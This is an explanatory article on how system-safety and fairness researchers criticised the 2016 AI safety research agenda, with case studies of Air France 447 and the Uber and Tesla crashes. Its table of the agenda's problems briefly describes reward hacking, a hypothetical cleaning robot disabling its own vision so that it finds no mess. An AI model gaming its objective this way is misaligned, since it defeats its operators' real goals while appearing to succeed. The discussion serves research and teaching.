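# System-safety critiques of AI safety from fairness and accountability researchers, 2019–2023

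## What is system safety, and which idea of AI safety was it used to criticise?

System safety is the branch of engineering that looks for hazards in a whole system: its machines and software, the people who operate them, and the companies and regulators responsible for them. Aviation depends on it. Between 2019 and 2023, a small group of researchers drew on system safety, and on moral and political philosophy, to criticise the field of AI safety. They argued that AI safety researchers were wrong to look for the source of harm inside an artificial agent, in its objective and training, because harm comes from the *sociotechnical system*, meaning software, people and institutions as a whole. They also held that somebody has to choose what counts as safe, and that this choice is political and can't be settled by a formula.

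Most of the critics worked in or close to the community around the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT, called FAT* until 2020). Researchers in this community study, among other things, how automated decisions discriminate and who is responsible when they do.

### The 2016 agenda

The critics' main target was the list of research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016). Google Brain, a research group at Google, led the work, with co-authors at OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford (OpenAI, *Concrete AI safety problems*, 2016). Amodei, Olah and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligent machines could make the subject needlessly speculative. They wanted problems that researchers could study through experiments with the machine learning of the time.

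"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave both a broad and a narrow definition of an accident. In the broad one, a designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". That could cover almost any disaster involving a computer. The narrower definition, in the introduction, places the cause in the machine learning. The harm comes from specifying the wrong objective function (the formula that scores outcomes, which training teaches the system to maximise), from carelessness about the learning process, or from some other mistake in implementing machine learning. The paper added that people in public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of such accidents.

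"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. Each of the five problems it lists is a way the robot could misbehave.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Where things go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that way is faster | Wrong objective: it leaves out the rest of the room |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess | Wrong objective: the robot can satisfy it without cleaning |
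| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone with the sweet wrappers, because it can seldom ask whose things they are | Right objective, but too expensive to consult often |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Right objective, but harm comes from trying things out |
| Distributional shift | Carry its office habits onto a factory floor | Right objective, but training conditions differ from use |

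The right-hand column follows the classification in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which sorts problems by "where in the process things went wrong". That process runs from writing an objective to training a system on it. A robot can cause an accident in this sense while working perfectly, because an agent with the wrong objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of catastrophic risk from October 2026, still uses the 2016 distinctions and states that accidental harm does not require every component to malfunction.

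The proposed remedies, like the problems, concern the robot's design. A designer could reduce the robot's reward for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many similar objects to list. A more general remedy is to penalise the robot for any change to the room, measured as the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between its present state, $s_i$, and its initial state, $s_0$. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such a robot would also resist changes that other people make. So they considered comparing the future under the robot's actual plan with the future under a plan, $\pi_{null}$, in which it does almost nothing. This would penalise the robot only for its own effects, but doing almost nothing is a poor baseline if the robot is carrying a heavy box when it stops. They also recognised that side effects are a proxy for harm to other people's interests, and one of their suggestions was an agent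 that works with a human to achieve the human's goals.

This careful work is *agent-centric*, in that it treats safety as a matter of an agent's objective, training and behaviour. It treats the other people in the building as part of what the robot must take into account, and it doesn't consider anyone running a cleaning company.

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged discrimination as a problem but explicitly left it outside their scope. They expressed strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, then set it aside to focus on accidents, which they treated as "another class of problem". Near the end, they returned to these topics, added abuse and transparency, and gave each a guiding question. For fairness, they asked how to make sure that machine learning systems don't discriminate. They called research on these topics urgent and said that many of them overlap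 with accidents.

A company's supervision of its staff, its response to warnings and the powers of its regulator all affect whether accidents, in the everyday sense of the word, happen. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" includes none of these in its five problems or its list of neighbouring topics. The nearest heading on that list, "Policy", covers the economic and social consequences of machine learning. The paper mentions engineers who verify safety-critical systems by formal proof, including the collision avoidance system for American aircraft, and says that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. It does not mention system safety engineering, and none of its 170 references is to Nancy Leveson, the field's best-known theorist.

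Amodei and colleagues expected systems that only output a recommendation to people to have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", and worried more about systems that act directly on the world. That judgement has since been disputed. Several of the cases that the critics later collected, in medicine, policing and welfare, involve systems that make recommendations.

### Hazards, losses and control

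Leveson is a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers in her tradition like to teach with the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. The lander had to descend on its engines and switch them off when sensors in its legs detected touchdown. The movement of the legs unfolding, high above the surface, could also make a sensor give a brief signal. Engineers knew about this signal, but the written requirements for the software did not describe it. The lander sent no data during its descent, but investigators thought the most probable explanation was that the software mistook this signal for touchdown and cut the engines about 40 metres up. If they were right, the spacecraft fell even though nothing had broken and the software had followed its written requirements.

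The *loss* here is the spacecraft and its mission. In system safety, a loss, also called an *accident*, is an outcome that engineers want to prevent. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a tutorial on Leveson's method for finding hazards, defines both terms as an undesired or unplanned event that results in deaths, injuries, property damage or the like. The method's handbook, as quoted by the open-source software foundation Eclipse, defines a loss as involving "something of value to stakeholders", with examples ranging from loss of life to lost reputation and leaked data. Leveson's *Safety-III* defines safety as freedom from losses that the stakeholders find unacceptable. It does not specify who counts as a stakeholder, which the critics would emphasise.

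*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's definition of a *hazard* to AI. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under a particular set of worst-case conditions in its surroundings. For the lander, the hazard was having its engines off in mid-air. Leveson's example is a hospital patient receiving the wrong medicine, which is a hazard even though it often does no harm. Distinguishing hazards from losses is useful because designers cannot change Martian gravity or a patient's allergies, but they can often keep the system out of the state in which those things become deadly.

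Safety is also an *emergent property*, which means it arises from the way components interact and belongs to none of them alone. Leveson gives the example of a gun, which is both reliable and safe when someone fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves. Firing the same gun in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe, although the gun is unchanged and just as reliable.

If safety belongs to the whole system, engineers have to secure it by limiting what the parts may do and how they may affect one another. Each such limit is a *safety constraint*. The lander needed a constraint that its engines keep running until it stood on the ground. Engineers could have enforced this, for example, with software that ignored signals from the legs above a certain height, or with a review in which the people who tested the legs read the software team's requirements. *Hard Choices in Artificial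 Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) quotes Leveson as saying that accidents happen through "inadequate control or enforcement" of the constraints on how people develop, design and operate a system.

*Control* here covers valves and lines of code, but also supervisors, licensing rules, and workplaces where people feel able to report trouble. The *safety control structure* is the set of people, organisations and rules responsible for enforcing the constraints, together with the feedback that passes between them. That feedback is easily lost, and managers can't enforce a constraint if they never learn it has been violated. At the Texas City oil refinery, where an explosion killed fifteen workers in 2005, assessments of the workplace culture agreed that the organisation discouraged staff from reporting safety problems upward, according to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*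 (2026). The structure doesn't need a machine at its centre. Leveson's main book, *Engineering a Safer World*, has a section on the approval and withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx, in which the system to be redesigned is the one that keeps drugs safe.

Leveson denies that accidents have a root cause. She wants investigators to find out why the control structure did not prevent the loss. Her method for analysing a system before an accident happens is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts list the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how those could come about. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* presents the method as an extension of older techniques that covers both component failures and unsafe interactions between components that have not failed.

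It is harder to say how much this way of thinking has achieved. Leveson credits the practice of designing the whole system for safety with a "spectacular" fall in accidents in some industries, above all aviation. But she is the approach's chief advocate, and aircraft engines and instruments also improved over the same decades. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* acknowledges that many losses still result from ordinary breakdowns.

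### Two meanings of "accident"

Both traditions use the word *accident*, and some events, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, fit both senses. Its designers wanted a soft landing and the system they built produced a harmful surprise, which is enough for the broad definition of 2016. The loss itself meets the system safety definition. Both groups would also agree that an accident can happen without anything breaking. Both would repair the specification, but a system safety engineer would then ask why the people who knew about the false signal had not got it into the requirements.

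Other events are accidents in only one of the two senses. This section calls an accident in the 2016 agenda's sense a *design accident*. Suppose the manager of the office knows that the cleaning robot throws away things that temporary staff leave overnight, but she has compared the complaints with the price of a fix and decided to carry on. Nothing unexpected happens from then on, so there is no design accident. The temporary staff keep losing their belongings, and that is a loss if anyone counts them as stakeholders. Whether an event is a design accident depends on what the designer intended, while whether it is a loss depends on what people value, including people who had no part in the design.

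In 2020 Raji and Dobbe made this difference central to their case in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They wrote that those who control a system sometimes choose its priorities knowing that these will harm people with less influence, which is hard to describe in a vocabulary that assumes a well-meaning designer. They also quoted the 2016 sentence by Amodei and colleagues about sorting problems by where in the process things went wrong, inserting "technical AI design" in square brackets before "process". The insertion is a fair reading, since every category in the original concerns an objective, the effort of evaluating it, or learning. It needs more support as a criticism, because a paper may choose its subject. The critics therefore had to show that staying within that subject leads people to misunderstand the accidents it is supposed to cover, and they used investigations of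 real accidents to make that argument.

Besides accidents, the critique targeted *value alignment*, the project of building systems whose objectives match human values, often by having the system learn those values from what people do. Dobbe and colleagues objected that this project assumes a structure of values already exists for a machine to find. They argued that sometimes people have not agreed on any standard and their options are on a par, meaning that the two can be compared but are not equal, and neither is better.

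### The critics and their papers

The texts appeared in an order that their usual citation dates hide.

- **November 2019.** Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, put the first version of their argument on the preprint server arXiv. Dobbe and Gilbert, in *Hard Choices in AI Safety*, presented it at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference the same year.
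- **February 2020.** The paper had a one-page entry at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).
- **April 2020.** Raji and Dobbe presented their paper at ML-IRL (2020), an online workshop of the ICLR conference about the gap between machine learning in theory and in use. They posted it to arXiv only in December 2023.
- **July 2021.** A much revised *Hard Choices* came out in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.
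- **2022.** Dobbe finished his chapter on system safety for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* in January. In June it had a one-page entry at FAccT, in Seoul.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* is a workshop paper from before the large chatbots, though readers may find it dated late 2023 or 2024. Its authors had made all of these arguments publicly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

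System safety also entered the critique more slowly than the later texts suggest. The 2019 preprint uses the phrase once, in passing, and does not cite Leveson. It draws on the philosophers Ruth Chang, for hard choices, and Elizabeth Anderson, for the value of dissent in a democracy. Raji and Dobbe do not cite Leveson either, although the official crash investigations they used had already found organisational causes. Leveson's account of emergence and constraints first appears in the 2021 version, and the whole 2022 chapter is built around her lessons.

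Roel Dobbe is an author of all three works, so the "group" looks more like one researcher and his collaborators. He trained as a control engineer and took his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018. He was then one of the first postdoctoral researchers at the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social consequences of AI, before moving to Delft University of Technology (Dobbe 2025, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*). Inioluwa Deborah Raji was at AI Now when they wrote together. Yonatan Mintz works in operations research, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert was a doctoral student in machine ethics at Berkeley with a background in philosophy and sociology. Their work was close to FAccT but mostly developed outside it. Of the three works, only the 2022 chapter has an entry in the conference's proceedings, a single page long.

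They also had ties to AI safety. In 2019 Dobbe and colleagues described two communities, one around FAT* that worked on present-day injustices such as racism and economic inequality, and one that worked on existential risk, the danger of irreparable harm to a whole civilisation. They thought people in both had begun to see the limits of putting values into formulas, and they hoped to connect the two. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley centre for research on value alignment, funded Gilbert, according to the acknowledgements in the 2021 version. When the AIES conference accepted the paper, CHAI announced it on its website, and CHAI's *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) introduced him as one of the centre's researchers. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who works on AI safety, gave feedback on drafts of both the 2016 agenda and the 2021 article.

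## How did fairness researchers come to see safety as a matter of institutions?

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued at the FAT* conference that their own field was looking for fairness in the wrong place. When Dobbe and colleagues wrote ten months later that fairness researchers had begun to see the limits of formulas, they could cite this paper.

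Computer scientists had by then spent about a decade writing mathematical definitions of fairness. A definition might require, for example, that a model make mistakes equally often about Black and white people, and an algorithm would then adjust the model until it met the definition. Selbst and colleagues observed that almost all of this work treated the model as a box that takes in data and puts out predictions, and ignored the people who would use it. They called this an *abstraction error*. They argued that fairness is a property of whole systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that a tool inside one of those systems can't be fair on its own. They had worked in the field themselves and thought most of the individual papers were excellent on their own terms.

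### Five traps in one courtroom

Selbst and colleagues' main example is a score that American judges see soon after an arrest, when deciding whether the defendant goes home, goes home on bail or stays in jail. The score is a software estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss his court date. The researchers described five mistakes people can make with a tool like this and called them traps.

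A designer falls into the **framing trap** by modelling only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. The seller of a risk score may promise that racial disparity will stay below some percentage if the court uses the recommended cut-offs. But judges make the decision, and they don't follow the scores consistently. Suppose the software recommends jail for 30 of every 100 Black defendants and 30 of every 100 white defendants. A judge accepts every recommendation about the Black defendants but releases ten of the white defendants whom the software flagged. She then jails 30 Black defendants and 20 white defendants, even though the software recommended jail at the same rate for both groups.

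People fall into the **portability trap** when they move a tool to a setting it wasn't built for. Programmers learn to admire code that works anywhere, so a company with a "fair" hiring screen might well offer the same method to courts. An employer whose screen lets through a weak candidate wastes an interview, but a person whom a court's score wrongly marks as a risk may stay locked up. Even two court districts can differ too much to share a tool. Machine learning has techniques for adapting a model to a new setting, but they represent the setting only as a change in the statistics of the data.

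The **formalism trap** is the belief that a formula can hold the full meaning of fairness. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a risk score made by the company Northpointe, had unequal error rates for different racial groups. Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair because it was equally accurate for each group. Both claims can be true. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group would miss their court date, and 20 out of 100 in another. A score flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80 per cent of its flags are correct, and it flags 80 per cent of the people who would miss court. But of the people who would have turned up, it wrongly flags 10 out of 50 in the first group (20 per cent) and only 4 out of 80 in the second (5 per cent).

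No cleverer design would remove the conflict. If $p$ is the share of a group who would miss court, $v$ the share of warnings that are correct and $c$ the share of absentees whom the score catches, then the share of reliable people it wrongly flags is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot c$$

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. If $p$ differs between two groups, a score with the same $v$ and $c$ for both must wrongly flag people in one group more often, unless all its warnings are correct. A court therefore has to choose which kind of equality it cares about, and more calculation can't settle that choice.

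Selbst and colleagues went further, doubting that any of the formulas validly described fairness. Whether a decision is legal often depends on how it was made. Firing a woman because of her race is illegal, but firing her for some other reason may be legal, even though she loses her job either way. People also keep revising what counts as discrimination through court cases and campaigns, so a developer who writes one definition into software takes a side in an ongoing dispute.

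Designers fall into the **ripple effect trap** when they forget that a tool changes the setting it enters. A judge may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or may resent a private company's influence on her work. If judges then use scores in sentencing, a measure of dangerousness may crowd out other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation, that nobody has quantified. Defendants adapt too. One COMPAS question concerned how many of their friends had been arrested, and defendants can easily guess that a low number helps them.

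The last trap, the **solutionism trap**, is to start from the technology and never ask whether anyone should build it. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release those charged with non-violent offences, without any new technology. Selbst and colleagues suggested that designers take the traps in reverse order, so that they ask whether to build a system before they start modelling. They accepted that designers sometimes can't make that decision, as in Pennsylvania, where the law requires a risk score for sentencing.

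Selbst and colleagues argued by example and didn't test whether designers who avoid the traps produce fairer courts. They also left open where designers should draw the boundary of a system, since a courtroom depends on the police, the police depend on a budget, and so on. They conceded that modelling everybody involved would lose the benefits of abstraction, and advised designers to include at least one social element alongside the technical ones.

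Fairness researchers came to see safety as a matter of institutions through science and technology studies, the social science of how technologies get made and used. They did not cite Leveson, but her system-safety tradition has a better answer to the question of how much of an organisation to analyse. Its analysts include as much as they need to trace how the losses they have listed could happen.

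### Blaming the pilots

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explained why it may be wrong to blame the most obvious person when an automated system fails, such as the judge in a court that uses a bad score. Madeleine Clare Elish is an anthropologist who then worked at the Data & Society Research Institute, as did Selbst and boyd. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in automated systems a person can instead protect the machine's reputation, by taking the blame for a failure that he or she had limited power to prevent. She called such a person a *moral crumple zone*. She opened with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, but took her main cases from older industries.

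One of them is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, which the autopilot needs to work. An Airbus normally prevents its pilots from stalling, which means flying with the wings at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. Without the sensors, the plane switched to a mode that lacked this protection and left two fairly young pilots to fly it. They had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the computers.

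Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one pilot raised it. The other tried to take over, but neither could feel through his control stick what the other was doing, and soon one was pushing while the other pulled. When the angle of attack reached 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. So whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

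French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's responses, poor training and the way the aircraft gave feedback. American news reports led with the pilots. In the second half of its story, CNN mentioned that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

Elish blamed the practice of certifying an autopilot separately from the pilots who use it. Regulators certify it as a piece of software, which works correctly by their standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Decades of research had found that people are bad at taking over in an emergency after hours of watching a screen, but no certificate covers that handover. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot appears to be the only one that failed. This is an example of the framing trap, because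 the regulator has approved one part of a system whose safety depends on how that part and the pilots work together.

Elish called the stall a relatively simple problem and said the pilots had enough information to react, so readers may disagree about how limited the pilots' control was. She also gave a counterexample to her concept, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. Two accidents chosen for their drama can show that moral crumple zones exist, but not how common they are. Elish did not oppose automation, which she credited with making flying much safer overall.

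Later in 2019 Dobbe and colleagues applied this idea to a dispute about discrimination, which they treated as a dispute about safety. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had used Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs. People of colour made up a disproportionate share, 40 per cent, of the members it wrongly matched. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for such a serious use. Dobbe and colleagues described the ACLU's conclusion as a finding that the system was unsafe for uses such as policing. They then asked whether the engineers who build the system or the officials who run it should make it robust, and called this the problem of defining the moral crumple zone.

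### Three fields and the dangers they grew up with

Gilbert, who co-wrote "Hard Choices", also worked with four other researchers on *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean et al., 2021). They compared AI safety with fair machine learning and "human-in-the-loop autonomy", their name for work on robots, driverless cars and power grids that have to interact with people. They argued that each field was organised around a different danger.

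| Field | Danger | Technical response | Where its view stays narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Extinction | Forecasting; value alignment | Considers wider effects on society, but only in formal terms |
| Fair machine learning | Inequality | Fairness criteria; accountability | May treat a loan and a jail decision as the same problem |
| Human-in-the-loop autonomy | Physical accidents | Mathematical guarantees that a machine stays out of dangerous states | Mostly studies one person with one machine |

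Andrus and colleagues saw all three fields as attempts to escape the framing trap, because each considers more of the human context than ordinary machine learning or robotics does. Fair machine learning sometimes still considers too little of it, so a method suited to banks gets used in a courtroom. They thought all three fields were liable to the formalism trap. For instance, engineers might prove that a driverless car can always brake in time, while the people around it judge its reliability by whether they can predict what it will do. They gave AI safety some credit on ripple effects, since its researchers look further ahead than most engineers do. But they complained that most technical researchers simply model the effects of driverless cars on roads and traffic, without asking whether such cars should dominate transport at all.

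Their account of AI safety leaves out "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", in which Amodei and colleagues focused on accidents. The bottom row of the table might describe that work as well as the top row does. The comparison is fairer to the work on value alignment at Berkeley, where Gilbert was based.

As a remedy, Andrus and colleagues proposed that graduate students in AI train in clinics, as doctors and lawyers do, and spend long periods with the people their systems will affect. They cited aerospace as a model because its engineers have to understand flight-deck procedures and air traffic control as well as aircraft.

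### An audit borrowed from older industries

Raji had a more detailed plan for learning from aerospace. At FAT* in January 2020, she and eight co-authors from Google presented *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020), which described a procedure for companies to audit their own AI products before release. The paper started from the observation that a product can be reliable and still do harm, just as a power station can run perfectly and still pollute a river.

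The researchers took checklists from aerospace, along with traceability, the ability to follow each requirement to the part of the design that meets it. Their main tool, also common in aerospace, was Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and decides which matter most. They took the idea of *intended use* from medical devices. American law regulates a device according to what it is for, so a flat piece of wood is a medical device if it is meant for pressing down a tongue, but not if it is meant for an ice lolly. Likewise, the same image-recognition algorithm would need far more scrutiny for finding tumours than for finding cats. Device makers must also keep a file that documents every stage of design. The researchers' model of an internal auditor came from finance, where the auditor works for the company and can see its records and question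 its staff.

The resulting audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues tried it on two imaginary clients. One wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The auditors notice that it will not work for people who smile differently, including some autistic people, and their remedies include an opt-in button as well as better training data. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm may lead officials to break up a family that could have recovered, and a child may die if the tool misses a case. The auditors may advise this client to drop the project.

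Raji and colleagues cited Leveson's warning that a series of local decisions, each sensible by itself, can add up to a disaster, so her work had reached the fairness community before Raji and Dobbe presented their own paper. But the tool Raji and colleagues relied on most is older than Leveson's approach and starts from the ways things fail. It would be a poor guide to an accident like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, if investigators were right that nothing had broken.

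The audit also has an institutional weakness, which Raji and colleagues admitted. Auditors who have the same employer as the product team may protect the company's reputation, and they measure the product against principles the company chose for itself. In aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audits are only one of the checks companies have to pass.

Andrew Smart, who shared first authorship with Raji, has since become more critical. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, lists "model-focused auditing and documentation practices" among the AI industry's "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". This criticism applies more to the checklists and standard forms of 2020 than to that audit's interviews with engineers, which were meant to show how a company really makes its decisions.

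### Does the argument carry over to safety?

By 2021, Dobbe and colleagues were treating fairness and safety together, writing that research on safety-critical systems had shown values "such as safety or fairness" to be emergent. The passage they quoted in support, by Leveson and a co-author, is about safety and doesn't mention fairness. The two ideas had separate origins, and how well they fit together depends on whether the question is where safety is located or whether people agree on what it is.

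Fairness and safety both depend on the whole system, including the people in it. A judge can undo the guarantee that came with a fair score, and a confused crew can crash an aircraft with a properly certified autopilot. In both cases someone approved one component, but the approval meant little once other people behaved in ways it hadn't allowed for. Kroll and colleagues now treat both fairness and safety benchmarks as component tests that are necessary but can't establish that a system is safe. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* takes the same view of model evaluations and cites Dobbe for it.

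Sometimes the same fault makes a system both unfair and dangerous. Kroll and colleagues recall an American model that chose patients for extra care by predicting what their care would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated how sick Black patients were. Its developers had worried about bias but still missed it.

Fixing components is still useful. The new sensors that Airbus was installing would probably have prevented the crash of Flight 447, regardless of any problems with the training and the controls.

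The analogy is much weaker when it comes to agreement about what counts as harm. ProPublica and Northpointe could accept each other's figures about COMPAS and still disagree about whether it was fair, whereas nobody disputes that the deaths of 228 people were a loss. Aerospace engineers can work to a numerical limit for critical systems, one failure in a billion hours of use, because everyone involved wants to avoid the same thing. Raji and colleagues noted this difference in 2020, pointing out that safety engineers usually have a threshold below which they call a risk tolerable. They hoped that people working on AI ethics could develop something similar.

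Still, somebody had to choose the one in a billion, and such choices get harder when protecting one person endangers another. For any given version of the imaginary child abuse tool, an agency that lowers the threshold to catch more abuse will also investigate more innocent families. Everyone may agree that it is terrible for a child to die, and terrible to take a child from a family that could have recovered, but the agency still has to decide how many innocent families it will investigate for each child it protects. The two kinds of error also mostly harm different people. Physical harm can therefore be as contested as fairness, but a critic has to show that it is contested in the case at hand, and can't infer it from what happened to the definitions of fairness.

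## Do real accidents fit the 2016 list of AI safety problems?

Raji and Dobbe examined how well the 2016 list of problems describes real failures of AI systems. For three of the five problems (safe exploration, negative side effects and scalable oversight), they found a real case that matched each definition and asked what the definition missed. They thought few people had compared such lists with real disasters, and they called their short workshop paper an initial investigation.

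"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" concludes that the list covers some of what goes wrong in real accidents. But it finds that the reported cause is "hardly ever" a technical malfunction and more often a network of bad interactions between a system, its users and other people. The best evidence comes from two road deaths, because federal investigators published long reports on both.

### Two car crashes

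Raji and Dobbe applied the idea of safe exploration, or learning by trial without disastrous errors, to companies that develop self-driving cars on public roads. Uber hired people to sit in experimental cars and log thousands of miles, while Tesla used data from cars it had already sold. Both companies put pedestrians and other drivers at risk to collect data, and both should have expected their software to fail sometimes. So Raji and Dobbe thought investigators should ask what protection the companies had provided against those failures.

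On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

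| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | How the car responded to her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No response |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Sometimes a vehicle, sometimes an unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned a path around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second |
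| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but it discarded those positions every time the object's classification changed. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Uber also hadn't programmed the software to expect people to cross the road away from a pedestrian crossing, even though it used motorised dummies to train its human operators to watch for them.

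Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash, not just to make the impact less severe. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled during tests, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In simulations, Volvo's system avoided Herzberg in 17 out of 20 variations of her movements. In the other three, it slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour, compared with 39 in the actual collision.

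The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact, while an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. A camera was pointed at her, but Uber's managers rarely reviewed the recordings, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones in the previous year. They had retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The division had no safety department, and its head of operations, who doubled as safety manager, had no experience in safety management.

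The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, impaired by drugs, crossed the road outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona did too little to oversee the tests. Raji and Dobbe mistakenly wrote that the NTSB declared the official cause to be Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Dobbe reported the finding correctly in his 2022 chapter.

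The other death was near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, when Joshua Brown's Tesla drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning left across his side of the highway. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), he had used it for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Autopilot let him go almost six minutes without touching the wheel. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use Autopilot only on certain kinds of road, which did not include this one, but the software let him switch it on.

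Raji and Dobbe mentioned news reports that the car had failed to tell the white side of the lorry from the sky. The investigators found a more basic limitation. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise traffic crossing the car's path. The federal road safety regulator asked a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its emergency braking could do this in cars of that period. The regulator found no defect in the Tesla. The car crashed with everything working as its engineers had specified, as did the Mars lander, if the lander's investigators were right.

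Raji and Dobbe described this verdict more accurately than the Tempe one. They correctly reported that the NTSB blamed overreliance on automation and found that checking for hands on the wheel was a poor way to keep a driver engaged. But they left out the first item in the NTSB's statement of probable cause, the lorry driver's failure to give way. The second item was Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation, and the statement listed Autopilot's design as contributing to that overreliance. They also wrote that a "bewildered and terrified driver" was not prepared to act, but investigators found no sign that Brown knew he was about to crash.

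### What survives the correction

In both cases, Raji and Dobbe made the verdict sound closer to their own thesis than it was, but the reports do contain the facts they needed. Each company relied on a person to supervise a machine that seldom failed, a job people do badly, and neither had an effective way to make sure the person was watching. In a statement added to the Tempe report, the NTSB's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, refused to call the crash an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable". On the day the Board adopted its Florida report, its chairman said that Tesla's "operational limitations" had played a major role, according to Fortune's *Tesla’s Autopilot Played a ‘Major Role’ in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017).

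It's also unclear how much the order of the causes matters. The NTSB put the distracted operator ahead of the managers who didn't check on her, but Leveson would see little point in ranking them. If the aim is to prevent the next crash, the managers matter at least as much, because they can change how hundreds of operators work. The NTSB itself thought that Uber's organisational reforms could have the most long-term benefit of all the changes it made after the crash.

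In their 2020 paper, Raji and Dobbe also made a stronger claim that is less well supported. They wrote that in both crashes the primary cause was people's lack of engagement with a safety feature, "rather than the technical function of the safety feature itself". But in Tempe the technical function mattered a great deal. Volvo's braking system would probably have saved Herzberg or at least slowed the car, and better software would probably have done the same. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to what Uber told the NTSB, its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Herzberg might have lived if Uber had changed any one of several things, some technical and some organisational, so the evidence supports adding organisational causes to the technical ones but not replacing them.

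### Was it exploration?

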